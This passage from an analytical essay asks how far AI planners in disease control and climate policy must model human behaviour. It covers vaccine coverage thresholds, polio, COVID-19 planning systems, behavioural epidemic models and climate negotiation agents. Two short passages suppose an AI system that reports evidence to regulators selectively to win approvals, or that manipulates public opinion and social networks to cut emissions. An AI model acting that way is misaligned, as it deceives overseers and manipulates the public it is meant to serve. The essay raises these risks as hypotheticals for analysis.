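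Vaccine trials also depend on how people outside the trial behave. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 volunteers to test its COVID-19 vaccine, but the 95% efficacy figure came from just 170 infections, 8 in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group. Such a trial finishes sooner where the virus is spreading quickly. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) lists the choice of trial locations among the decisions that relied on long-range forecasts of the pandemic, and those forecasts turned out to depend heavily on how people react to risk.

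Regulators are easier to predict than most people because they publish their rules, partly so that companies know what to expect. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI sets out a seven-step procedure for judging whether an AI model is credible enough for a given use. Singh notes that it doesn't cover AI used in early discovery. That seems reasonable, since trials will test the molecule however its designers found it, and people can trust the drug without having to trust a model like AlphaFold that helped find it.

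A system that prepares the application, by contrast, has to persuade the reviewers. If its developers score it on approvals, it has a control incentive over what the reviewers believe. It can change their beliefs by presenting good evidence or by reporting selectively.

Manufacturers have to build capacity before they know whether a product will sell. In 2020 the US government dealt with this by paying for doses of several COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished. This approach involves bargaining with a handful of firms, and it reduces how much anyone needs to predict, because a firm that has signed a contract has told the planner what it will do.

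### How many people have to accept a vaccine

The number of people involved jumps once a vaccine is ready, and for an infectious disease it's possible to calculate how many of them must accept it. The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Suppose a share *c* of the population gets a vaccine that fully protects a share *e* of those who receive it. Then a share *ce* is immune, and each case infects on average

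R = R₀(1 − *ce*)

others. An outbreak dies out if R is below 1, which requires

*c* > (1 − 1/R₀)/*e*.

R₀ for measles is often estimated at 12 to 18. With R₀ = 15 and a vaccine efficacy of 0.97, roughly that of two doses, the critical coverage is about 96%. If 10% of people refuse and everyone else is vaccinated, each case still infects about 1.9 others. At that rate, a single case leads to about 25 new cases in the fifth round of infection.

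| R₀ | Coverage needed at 97% efficacy | New infections per case if 10% refuse | The same with a perfect vaccine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 82% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 93% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 96% | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The last column matters most for an AI system that is good at biology. If one person in ten refuses a measles vaccine, each case still infects 1.5 others, even if the vaccine never fails. Once refusals exceed 1/R₀ of the population, about 7% for measles, no improvement in efficacy can make up for them. Below that level, a more effective vaccine does help. One dose of measles vaccine is about 93% effective, and at that efficacy the required coverage is slightly more than 100%, so one dose could not stop measles even if everybody took it.

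The formula assumes that people mix at random and that refusals are spread evenly, but parents who refuse vaccination often live near each other and send their children to the same schools. If 30% of the pupils at one school are unvaccinated and the pupils mix mainly with each other, each case there could infect nearly five others, even if the county's vaccination rate is 96%. A planner who knows only the county average would miss this risk.

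Forecasts of refusal by neighbourhood are still averages, but they would show where to send nurses. A local doctor whom the family already trusts may be the right person to change a particular parent's mind.

### Smallpox and polio

Smallpox is the only human disease that a deliberate campaign has eradicated. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its programme in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease gone in 1980. The R₀ of smallpox is commonly put at around 5, so mass vaccination alone would have had to make about 80% of people everywhere immune.

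The smallpox campaign found a way to work with fewer vaccinations. In late 1966 an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, William Foege, was short of vaccine, so his team looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The method worked because nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed an unmistakable rash, they seldom infected others before the rash appeared, and vaccination still helped a few days after exposure. Teams could therefore see where the virus was and vaccinate people before it spread further. The vaccine also left a scar, so teams could see who had already been vaccinated.

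The biology of smallpox reduced the number of people who had to cooperate, but nearly everyone around each case still had to. Health workers needed villagers to report outbreaks, so they offered rewards for reports. They learned where to look by asking at markets and schools. This work required a great deal of knowledge about human behaviour, and the field staff held nearly all of it. The historian Paul Greenough has documented that some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force in the campaign's last years. Ending smallpox required changes in what people did as well as technology, though the changes were far smaller than mass vaccination would have required.

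Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so by the time a paralysed child reaches a clinic, the virus has usually passed through many others. Teams can't vaccinate around cases they don't know about, so they have to reach nearly every young child. They have to do this repeatedly because the oral vaccine takes several doses to protect reliably.

Wild poliovirus remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 48 cases by October 2026, with 42 in Afghanistan and 6 in Pakistan. A slightly later count in UA.News' *Pakistan records seven wild poliovirus cases since start of 2026* (2026) gives Pakistan 7. The Afghan figure needs confirmation, and the Afghan health ministry has reportedly questioned some of the cases, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Reports Six New Polio Cases, 2026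 Total Reaches 42* (2026). The WHO's August bulletin listed only 19 cases in Afghanistan and 3 in Pakistan, as reported in Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026).

If the October figures are right, the total is close to last year's 52, but Afghanistan's cases have risen from 21 to 42 while Pakistan's have fallen from 31. VOA links the Afghan rise to the Taliban's September 2024 ban on house-to-house vaccination, which leaves teams to vaccinate at mosques and other fixed sites. The timing fits reasonably well, since Afghanistan had two cases in 2022 and six in 2023. A former UNICEF official quoted by VOA also blames malnutrition and a lack of public awareness.

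While a few leaders ban vaccinators from going door to door in Afghanistan, a detailed model of Afghan parents would be of little use to a planning system. The system would instead have to predict what those leaders would accept in return for lifting the ban, or leave that to diplomats.

In Pakistan the obstacles are mostly refusal and violence. Attackers in Balochistan killed two police officers guarding a vaccination team in September 2026. Part of the distrust stems from 2011, when the CIA used a sham hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad while searching for Osama bin Laden. Militants afterwards treated vaccinators as possible spies. The operation's planners presumably did not take later polio cases into account. Deception that serves one goal can damage trust that another plan depends on years later.

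Pakistan has nevertheless made progress, with polio cases falling from 74 in 2024 to about 30 in 2025. Geo News' *Pakistan witnesses significant drop in polio cases in 2025* (2025) reports that that year's latest campaign vaccinated more than 98% of targeted children. Yet by August 2026 laboratories had found the virus in 118 sewage samples from Pakistan. Both can be true if the children whom teams cannot reach were never on the target list, or if local workers overstate their coverage. In either case, a planner that took the 98% at face value would overestimate how many children had been vaccinated.

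### Two systems from the COVID-19 pandemic

During an outbreak, governments have to act before a vaccine exists. Two AI systems from 2020 did parts of this work, and they differed considerably in what they represented about people.

In the summer of 2020 Greece reopened to tourists with far fewer tests than arrivals. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, the system that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. Every household filled in a form at least a day before arriving. Eva sorted travellers into types, used the test results of earlier arrivals to update its estimates of how many of each type were infected, and divided each port's tests among the types. The travellers it picked isolated for a day or two until their results came back.

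Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so most tests revealed little. Even if 5% of a region's travellers were infected, a very high rate, 20 tests would all come back negative more than a third of the time. If Eva had sent every test to the types of traveller that looked riskiest, it would soon have had no recent data on the rest. It therefore gave each type a score that rose with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate, so that some tests went to types with little data.

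Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva caught 1.85 times as many infected travellers in August and September as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules that target travellers by their home country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. The advantage shrank in October, when fewer tourists came and tests were less scarce. Nobody ran the alternatives, so these ratios come from reweighting Eva's own results. The country-based rules did worse because published statistics were almost useless for telling which countries infected travellers were coming from, and reported cases tended to lag behind infections among travellers by about nine days.

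Eva had almost no model of people. Its forms asked for age and gender, but all summer it defined types only by country and region. A region's infection rate depends on how people there behave, but Eva measured the rate every day, so it didn't have to predict their behaviour. Frequent measurement can often replace a model of people when the planner only needs to know about the next few days.

Eva still had considerable influence. On a typical day in peak season, about one in six arriving households had to take a test and isolate because Eva selected them. The algorithm alone made the selection, but officials set the budgets, the government backed the requirement, and the designers met Greece's COVID-19 committee twice a week.

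Officials kept more control over a decision in which travellers' behaviour mattered more. Eva could recommend requiring travellers from a risky country to show a negative test before departure, but the COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office made the decisions, which covered ten countries over the summer. The requirement reduced non-essential travel from a country by about 39%, so officials had to weigh infections against tourism. The designers could in theory have written this trade-off into the system, but officials found it hard to state their preferences that precisely and wanted to keep some flexibility.

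The other system addressed the much larger question of which restrictions a government should impose and when. In *From Prediction to Prescription*, Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) first trained a neural network on countries' daily case counts and records of their measures, such as closing schools and workplaces. Given a country's recent history and a set of measures, this network forecast the cases that would follow.

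The researchers then used simulated evolution to find good policies. They used the forecasts to test many candidate networks, each of which turned a country's situation into a set of restrictions. They then created slightly altered versions of the best candidates and repeated the process. Candidates scored well if they led to few predicted cases or to light restrictions. Because these goals conflict, the process produced a range of policies, from strict to lenient, for a human decision-maker to choose from. Early experiments suggested that workplace and school restrictions mattered most, and that governments could soften restrictions by alternating them over time.

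This system contained an implicit model of human behaviour. School closures reduce cases only as far as families stop mixing, so a network that has learned the average effect of closures has also learned an average of how people comply. Governments tended to close schools when deaths were rising and fear was also keeping people at home, so a network trained on the records can't easily separate the two effects and may overestimate the effect of closures. The policies it recommends could then work less well than predicted if a government used them at a calmer time. Alternating restrictions would also depend on people's willingness to keep complying, which the early data could hardly have captured.

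The experiments tested these policies only on the system's own forecasts, and most later work has the same limitation. One study covered in the review *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* simulated influenza in 379 British districts and trained an AI agent to time school closures. In single districts, the agent came close to the best possible policy, which the researchers had found by exhaustive search. This is good evidence that the agent could solve the simulated problem, but not that British families would behave as the simulation assumes.

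### When people react to the epidemic

Most epidemic models divide a population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups, and calculate how fast people move from one group to the next. In the simplest versions, people have the same number of contacts throughout the outbreak, so it can slow only as the number of susceptible people falls.

Real outbreaks often slow down much earlier because people become frightened. In 2014, some experts warned that Ebola might kill millions in West Africa. The toll was much lower, which Stanford Medicine attributes partly to changes in behaviour. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that models based on transmission also tended to overestimate deaths. The epidemiologist Alessandro Vespignani contrasts this with weather forecasting. "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway," he told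 Northeastern University (2025), whereas an epidemic spreads differently once people take precautions.

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, measured the error from ignoring these changes. They fitted four models to deaths from the first COVID-19 wave in 20 US locations. One model kept contacts fixed, and in the other three, transmission fell as deaths rose. Each of those three fitted better than the fixed-contact model in at least 18 locations. In all 20, the fixed-contact model gave a lower R₀ than the others, and it also predicted more infections in total.

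This is odd, because a less contagious virus should infect fewer people. But a model with fixed contacts can produce a peak in deaths only if a large part of the population has already caught the virus. To fit a wave that slowed early, it has to combine a low rate of spread with a great many unnoticed infections. Pant and colleagues found the same errors in artificial data for which they knew the right answers, so poor records can't be the whole cause.

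The error could carry over into a vaccination plan. If the true R₀ is 3 but a planner believes it is 2, the planner will aim for immunity in 50% of the population when controlling the outbreak requires 67%.

In one of their versions, each case infects R₀e^(−ζ*m*) others early in an epidemic, where *m* is the number of deaths per day and ζ measures how strongly people react to them. At ζ = 0.05, the strongest reaction they allowed for, 10 deaths a day reduce transmission to 61% of its normal level and 50 deaths reduce it to 8%. Infections stop growing when the expression equals 1, at

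*m* = ln(R₀)/ζ.

With R₀ = 3, the epidemic levels off at about 22 deaths a day, when hardly anyone may be immune. Doubling R₀ to 6 raises the figure only to about 36, whereas halving ζ, the strength of people's reaction to deaths, doubles it. So the daily death toll at which an epidemic levels off can depend more on how many deaths people tolerate than on how contagious the virus is. If people react late, deaths overshoot this level and then fall, people relax, and the epidemic returns. *Interplay between risk perception, behaviour, and COVID-19 spread* (2021) finds that such feedback produces long plateaus or repeated waves.

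The formula doesn't include the chance that an infected person dies. If a new treatment halved that chance, the model, taken literally, implies that people would take fewer precautions until deaths returned to about 22 a day, with twice as many infections. Real people are unlikely to respond so exactly, and the treatment would still help by letting them live more normally. But a planner who forecasts a treatment's benefit by assuming that behaviour won't change will probably overestimate that benefit.

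None of this requires a sophisticated human model. The review *Formulating human risk response in epidemic models* (2024) describes two kinds of model. In one, the researcher enters behaviour from outside, for example as a lower contact rate after a certain date. The other contains a rule for how people react. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, tested whether real movement data works better than a made-up rule in nine places, from Bogotá to London. One of their models used Google's records of people's movements. Another used a simple rule by which people become cautious as reported deaths rise and gradually return to normal when others do.

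Neither method was best everywhere, but the simple rule did slightly better overall. Its typical forecast error over four weeks was 0.64 times that of assuming deaths would stay at their latest level, compared with 0.67 for forecasts using movement data. This is partly because movement data stop at the present, so the forecaster has to assume that people will keep moving as they did last week.

Longer forecasts gain more from a rule for how people react to the epidemic. Rahmandad and colleagues compared 490,210 forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths from 61 models. Up to four or five weeks ahead, models that only fitted curves did better than most models of transmission, and after that the order reversed. Several of the better models also accounted for people's reactions. Since this was only a correlation, Rahmandad and colleagues built a very simple model that included them. Its forecasts were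 useful up to 20 weeks ahead and about as accurate as the best of the others. In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) also use hospital data to estimate how people weigh the risk of infection against the burden of precautions.

A system that only forecasts deaths therefore seems to need just a few numbers about how people behave on average. Choosing a policy is harder. None of the three models that Gozzi and colleagues compared distinguishes people who stay at home out of fear from people who stay at home because the government told them to. This distinction hardly matters for a forecast, but a minister deciding whether to lift the order needs to know which reason is keeping people at home. Lucas's objection to economic models applies here for the same reason.

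Models that fit the same data can also give very different estimates of how contagious a virus is. For Santiago de Chile, the model with movement data and the simple rule fitted the city's deaths about equally well, but the model gave an R₀ of 4.2 and the rule gave 1.87. With a perfect vaccine, the critical coverage would be 76% under the first estimate and 47% under the second.

### Cures that people already want

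Sick people want to get well, which is the best reason to doubt that ending disease requires much influence over people. Nobody had to persuade diabetics to take insulin once it became available in the 1920s. If an AI system found a cheap pill that cured pancreatic cancer in a week, patients would ask for it, doctors would prescribe it and manufacturers would compete to make it, all without any persuasion from the system.

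This argument is strongest for diseases that don't spread from person to person. Someone who refuses treatment puts no one else at risk, so there is no critical level of coverage to reach, and a cure that reaches 90% of patients removes about 90% of the harm. Cancer and heart disease kill far more people than measles and polio do, so a system that doesn't model people might in principle achieve most of what people mean by ending disease.

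Better technology can also reduce how much people have to do. Pills that prevent HIV work well if people take them every day, but many don't. Lenacapavir, a newer drug, needs only two injections a year. In a large trial among young women in South Africa and Uganda, reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 who got the injections caught HIV. Women who got daily pills caught it only slightly less often than researchers would have expected without any drug, mainly because few kept taking them. Lenacapavir is a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, and it replaced the hard problem of changing habits with one of supply and price.

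People seek a cure only if they know they are ill. Pills that cure hepatitis C in more than 95% of patients have existed for about a decade, and generic versions are cheap in many countries. But according to the WHO, only about a fifth of infected people had been treated by the end of 2022, and nearly two-thirds had never been diagnosed. The infection can go unnoticed for decades, so few of the undiagnosed had any reason to look for a cure.

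A successful vaccine also makes its own benefit harder to see, as Pielke noted of polio, and in 2004 Chris Bauch and David Earn used simple game theory to show how this affects demand. Suppose parents consider only their own child, and vaccinate if the expected harm from the disease exceeds the drawbacks they see in the vaccine. Once coverage reaches the critical level, the disease dies out and the chance of catching it is close to zero. Any perceived drawback, however small, is then enough to make the next parent decline. Vaccination by such parents would therefore stop short of eradicating the disease, even if the vaccine were excellent and free. Real parents also listen to doctors and care about other people's children, which is why many countries have reached high coverage anyway.

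Demand for some drugs is too high. Antibiotics spread around the world with little persuasion, and people now take them for colds, which antibiotics can't cure, while farmers feed them to healthy animals. Each unnecessary course gives resistant bacteria an advantage. An AI system could keep designing new antibiotics without modeling human behavior, but keeping each one effective depends on persuading or requiring people to use it less.

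## Climate change: energy technology, political response and solar geoengineering

Cheap solar power, like a good cure, spreads because people want it. But nearly everyone who uses energy adds to climate change, and most of the people harmed by a tonne of carbon dioxide have no say in whether somebody emits it. A planner could make clean technology cheaper, design policies that cut emissions, or cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space (solar geoengineering). The answers to the four questions differ considerably between these plans.

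| | Cheaper clean technology | Emissions policy | Solar geoengineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a system compute the plan without a human model? | Yes for designing panels and batteries, no for getting them connected | No, because results depend on governments adopting a policy and keeping it | Yes for the amount of cooling, no for how long states will maintain it |
| Who carries it out? | Manufacturers, builders and grid operators | Legislatures and regulators | One or a few governments |
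| Whose behaviour must change? | Buyers, who save money, and officials who grant permits | Most users of fossil fuels | Very few people, but for decades |
| Who influences people? | Mostly sellers, through low prices | Governments, through taxes, rules and treaties | The states that deploy it |

### Technology that people want to buy

In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, roughly a third of the capacity of all its existing power plants. Grid electricity had become expensive and unreliable and Chinese panels had become very cheap, so families and factories put panels on their roofs to save money. No national campaign had persuaded people to care about the climate.

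Panels became cheap through *learning by doing*, meaning that manufacturers find savings as they produce more. If the cost falls by a share *L* each time total installed capacity doubles, then after *n* doublings it is

C = C₀(1 − *L*)ⁿ,

where C₀ is the starting cost. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, cite a review of 11 ways of generating electricity in which many estimates of *L* lie between 2% and 20%. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in capacity, cut the cost by 89% if *L* is 20% but by only 40% if it is 5%. Solar panels have roughly followed the faster rate for decades, and battery packs cost about 90% less than in 2010. Moore and colleagues also note that standard energy models have repeatedly underestimated how fast renewable energy would grow.

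However, somebody has to buy the early, expensive units. From 2000 a German law guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, and later the Chinese authorities backed the factories. Pakistani families could ignore climate policy partly because other countries had adopted such policies twenty years earlier. An AI system good at chemistry might shorten this stage. If it found a battery material that was cheap to make from the start, the battery would need little or no subsidy. The system could find that material without predicting what any politician would do.

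The International Energy Agency estimated that solar, wind, nuclear power, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 were avoiding about 2.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, or 7% of the world total. Low prices were only part of the reason, because subsidies and regulations also drove many of those purchases. Energy emissions still reached a record that year because demand for energy grew faster than clean supply.

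Once solar panels are cheap, other factors limit how quickly solar power expands. At the end of 2023, projects with about 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect to the American grid, twice the capacity of all the country's power plants. Many were speculative and will never be built, but a typical project finished that year had taken about five years from its connection request. Better panels would not shorten that wait, and panels make up only around a third of the cost of a large American solar farm.

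Existing firms can speed up or slow down the shift to clean energy. Moore and colleagues cite the political scientist Leah Stokes, who found cases of both. Early support for wind power in Texas created an industry strong enough to defend the policy, but elsewhere small steps prompted established companies to lobby against further ones. A solar panel meets Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions for a good technological fix, but those conditions don't cover a utility that would lose money if its customers bought one. To predict how fast solar power will spread, a planner needs to know about a fairly small number of regulators, grid operators and utilities, but very little about the people who buy the panels, except that they want low bills.

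### What an integrated assessment model assumes about governments

Economists usually study emissions policy with an *integrated assessment model*, which joins a simple model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. The best known is DICE, by the economist William Nordhaus. In DICE, industrial emissions in a given year are

E = σ(1 − μ)Y,

where Y is the world's economic output, σ is the emissions that each unit of output would cause without any climate policy, and μ is the share of those emissions that policy prevents. Emissions raise the temperature, and warming destroys part of later output. Raising μ also uses up output, at a cost that climbs steeply as μ approaches 1. A computer searches for the path of μ that gives people the highest total welfare over several centuries, counting later welfare for less. It can then report the carbon price that would produce that path.

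The calculation assumes a single world government that adopts the calculated policy and is never voted out. Other models start from a target, such as 2 °C of warming, and find the cheapest energy system that meets it, which also assumes the political will to act. Volts, a newsletter and podcast on clean energy, explains that modellers typically set the level of policy as an input, so nothing that happens inside the model can change it.

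Economists had long recommended a carbon tax, and Canada's government returned most of the money from its tax to households. The tax still became so unpopular that in April 2025 a new prime minister from the same party cut the consumer rate to zero. Even if DICE had calculated the right tax for Canada perfectly, it would not have predicted that the tax would last only six years.

Using AI to search for policies doesn't by itself fix this. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents JUSTICE, a model that replaces the single planner with a learning agent for each region but still assumes that the regions cooperate. The paper acknowledges that the drastic cuts in the resulting policies are infeasible, partly because of geopolitics and the difficulty of implementing policies.

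### Adding people to the models

Beckage et al. (2018), in *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change*, were among the first to let people in a climate model react to the climate. They connected C-ROADS, an existing climate model, to the theory of planned behaviour, a standard theory in psychology. In the combined model, warming makes extreme heat more frequent. People notice and worry about the heat if it is worse than what they have recently got used to, but they gradually forget it. Whether worry leads them to cut emissions depends on what they think others do or approve of (the *perceived social norm*) and on how easy they think it is to change (*perceived behavioural control*). Lower emissions then slow the warming, and the cycle repeats.

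Nobody knows the right numbers for most of these steps, so Beckage et al. ran 766,656 simulations, each with a different combination of assumptions. Warming by 2100 ranged from 3.4 °C to 6.2 °C, compared with 4.9 °C when C-ROADS ran without simulated people. Some runs exceeded this baseline because social norms can also encourage high emissions.

If people responded only with changes they could easily undo, such as turning down the thermostat, warming stayed between 4.8 °C and 5.0 °C. Almost the whole range of warming came from changes that last and add up, such as insulating homes or passing laws. The range was widest under the assumption that people react strongly to the first few extreme events and little to later ones. Even a strong social norm had little effect if people felt unable to act on it. How quickly people noticed or forgot extreme weather made little difference to most runs.

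The study compares its 2.8 °C behavioural spread with the 3.5 °C spread from uncertainty about the physical climate, and concludes that both deserve similar effort. The comparison is rough because the behavioural spread covers every combination tried, however unlikely, while the physical one covers only values that climate scientists then considered likely, a range they have since halved. On the other hand, Beckage et al. didn't let annual emissions fall below 20 billion tonnes, and removing that floor lowered the coolest result by another 0.6 °C. The figures show that behaviour could matter about as much as physics, but not how likely any of these futures is.

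Moore and colleagues also modelled politics. In their model, people support, oppose or are neutral about climate policy, and tend to adopt the opinions of those around them. Policy, which the model represents as a carbon price, changes only if enough people want it to, and the number needed depends on a *status quo bias* in political institutions. A higher carbon price cuts emissions directly and also increases the use of clean technology, which lowers the technology's cost.

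The researchers used opinion surveys and carbon prices from nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020 to help narrow the likely values of nine of the model's parameters, and Sweden's carbon tax to help with two more. They then ran the model 100,000 times, also varying 11 parameters they couldn't check against past data, and sorted the results into five groups.

| Pathway | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100 | Main features |
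| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Emissions peak in the early 2030s and reach zero by 2080 |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support for policy spreads quickly, and effective technology spreads around the world |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Policy is the same as on the modal path, but clean technology stays expensive |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | People get used to warmer weather, and institutions respond slowly |
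| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | Divided groups rarely influence each other, and strong policy comes only after 2080 |

The social variables that mattered most were how strongly people influence each other's opinions, how much they mix with people who disagree with them, how readily institutions respond to public opinion, and whether people judge today's weather against the distant past or only recent years. Individual choices such as driving less rarely decided the outcome. Moore and colleagues point out that even the COVID-19 lockdowns temporarily cut carbon dioxide emissions by only 9% to 17%.

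These results matter for AI safety because a planner might use such a model to influence people. A system that used it to minimise emissions would have a control incentive over public opinion, since its outputs could affect emissions by changing opinion. The system could also use the model to identify who talks to whom and how persuasive they are, and then try to change those factors. A finance ministry could use the same model only to forecast whether a carbon price will survive the next election, without any AI system trying to change anyone's mind.

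### Is human response the largest uncertainty?

Neither study shows that human behaviour adds more spread to climate projections than physics does. Beckage et al. found that behaviour added slightly less, and Moore and colleagues didn't vary the physical climate, so their results can't be used to compare the two.

The runs allow a rough comparison of the warming added by political delay and by disappointing technology. Multiplying each pathway's share of the runs by its warming above the modal path gives 0.18 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13 °C for technical challenges, and 0.036 × 0.8 + 0.018 × 1.3 ≈ 0.05 °C for the two pathways with long political delays combined. On average, disappointing technology adds more than twice as much warming as political delay because it happens more often. This supports focusing on cheap technology.

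Long political delays may well be more common than the one run in twenty in that result, because the model's account of politics is based on eight years of data from nine rich countries. Those years came before Canada dropped its consumer carbon tax and before the United States passed a law in 2025 ending tax credits for wind and solar power early. Another reason for caution is that technology and politics are hard to separate. Moore and colleagues found that learning by doing starts only once enough people support a policy to pay for the first units, so the potential for lower costs makes no difference below that level of support.

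Cheap clean technology could prevent most future warming without political action, but stopping warming entirely would probably still require it. Carbon dioxide causes about 0.45 °C of warming for every trillion tonnes emitted, so today's emissions of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year add about 0.18 °C per decade. If clean technology became cheap enough to eliminate 70% of those emissions without any policy, the rest would still add about 0.05 °C per decade for as long as they continued. Much of the remainder would probably come from aircraft, cement and other things for which the clean version costs more, so somebody would have to pay firms to switch or force them to.

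### Governments that negotiate

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. Suppose four identical countries each choose a level of effort *m*, which costs the country making it *m*²/2, and each unit of effort is worth 1 to every country. A country considering only its own interests chooses *m* = 1, because any further effort would cost it more than it gains. If all four do this, each gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. If all four chose *m* = 4, each would get 16 − 8 = 8. But a country that dropped back to 1 while the others stayed at 4 would get 13 − 0.5 = 12.5. An agreement to stay at 4 therefore holds only if cheating costs a country at least the 4.5 it would gain. This is a general-sum game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

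RICE-N, which Tianyu Zhang and colleagues released in 2022, puts AI agents in a much more detailed version of this game. It builds on RICE, Nordhaus's multi-region version of DICE. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which each agent represents a region and decides how much to invest, how far to cut emissions and what tariffs to charge. The agents learn by trial and error over many simulated histories, each pursuing its own region's economic welfare.

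The agents have no built-in model of each other. Each gradually learns what works best given how the others behave, so its strategy contains an implicit prediction of how they will respond. These predictions cover only other agents of the same kind. The regions have no voters, oil companies or elections, and no treaty fails because a parliament refuses to ratify it.

Before each round of decisions, the agents negotiate under one of two sets of rules. In *Bilateral Negotiation*, each region tells every other region what cut it promises and what cut it wants in return, and the other region accepts or rejects the offer. Each region must then make at least the largest cut that any accepted offer requires of it. The simulation enforces this by removing smaller cuts from the region's options, so an agent can't break an agreement even when doing so would benefit it.

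Under *Basic Club*, regions that agree on a level of cuts form a club and charge tariffs on goods from regions that do less. *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), an entry in a competition based on RICE-N, gives an example in which a club at level 9 charges a level-7 region a tariff of at least 3, while a level-6 club may charge a level-8 region at most 2.

Both sets of rules reduced warming considerably with a small loss of production. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the club was self-sustaining in the settings tested, and both systems spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly than no negotiation did. But the survey also reports the researchers' warning that a uniform border tariff can act as a carbon tax on poor regions unless richer ones share money or technology.

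Another entry to the competition, *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023), tried to make promises safer by having each country state what it will do if others do enough. If one country offers to cut emissions by 50% provided the other cuts by at least 40%, and the other offers 40% in return for at least 30%, both conditions hold and both offers become binding. If either country withdraws, the other is no longer bound. A companion essay of the same title (2023) suggests that each country could pass its offer into law. Its own courts would then give the system a real enforcer, although a later parliament could repeal the law.

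Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, let agents break their promises and varied the penalty for doing so. Their four identical agents made yearly decisions from 2016 to 2085. Without a penalty, warming peaked at about 1.55 °C, and the agents did worse as a group than if they had all made the same fixed effort. A low penalty reduced the peak to about 1.48 °C, and every run turned out better than under equal effort. The agents still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments under the low penalty, but none under a medium one.

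With a high penalty, the agents stopped making ambitious promises. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that too much enforcement discourages participation, but the evidence for this is thin. They ran each setting only three times, the best run with a high penalty did almost as well as those with a medium one, and peak warming was about the same. In the four-country example above, a higher penalty would do no harm, because a country that intends to keep its promise never pays it. Learning agents sometimes break promises while trying things out, so they probably learn to promise less when penalties are severe. Governments may be cautious for a similar reason, since a recession or an election can make them miss a target they had meant to reach.

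Real climate agreements have much weaker enforcement than any of these. The Paris Agreement has no penalties for missing a target. The closest thing to a climate club is the European Union's border charge on carbon-intensive imports such as steel and cement, which took full effect in January 2026. In 2025, partly in response, Turkey passed a law to set up its own carbon market, while India and China have objected to the charge as protectionist. RICE-N might have predicted Turkey's response from the economics, but whether India retaliates depends more on its domestic politics and its view of European motives, which the model leaves out.

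### Cooling the planet without asking everyone

Solar geoengineering reverses the problem of cooperation, because one country might be able to act without the others, and households would not have to buy anything or change their habits. The most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would use aircraft to spray tiny reflective particles about 20 kilometres up, where large volcanic eruptions also put them. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a programme could cost a little over $2 billion a year for its first 15 years, which dozens of countries could afford.

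Economists call this a *free-driver* problem. If one country wants 0.5 °C of cooling, another 1 °C and a third 1.5 °C, the third can add particles until it gets what it wants, and the others have to live with the result. They could threaten it or try to warm the planet again, so the third country would need to predict their response well. Whether a country could control the temperature this way is disputed. A researcher quoted in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) finds that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. A fleet of special high-altitude aircraft would be difficult to hide for years, but a large state wouldn't need to hide it. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while governance lags behind.

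The cooling also has to continue. Roberts (2026) notes in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* that particles typically stay in the stratosphere for 12 to 18 months. If they stay for 15 months on average, about 9% would remain three years after the flights stopped. The carbon dioxide would still be there, so most of the warming that the particles had offset could return within a decade or two, which is called *termination shock*. If they had been offsetting 1 °C of warming, temperatures could rise several times as fast as they do now, leaving farmers and wildlife much less time to adapt.

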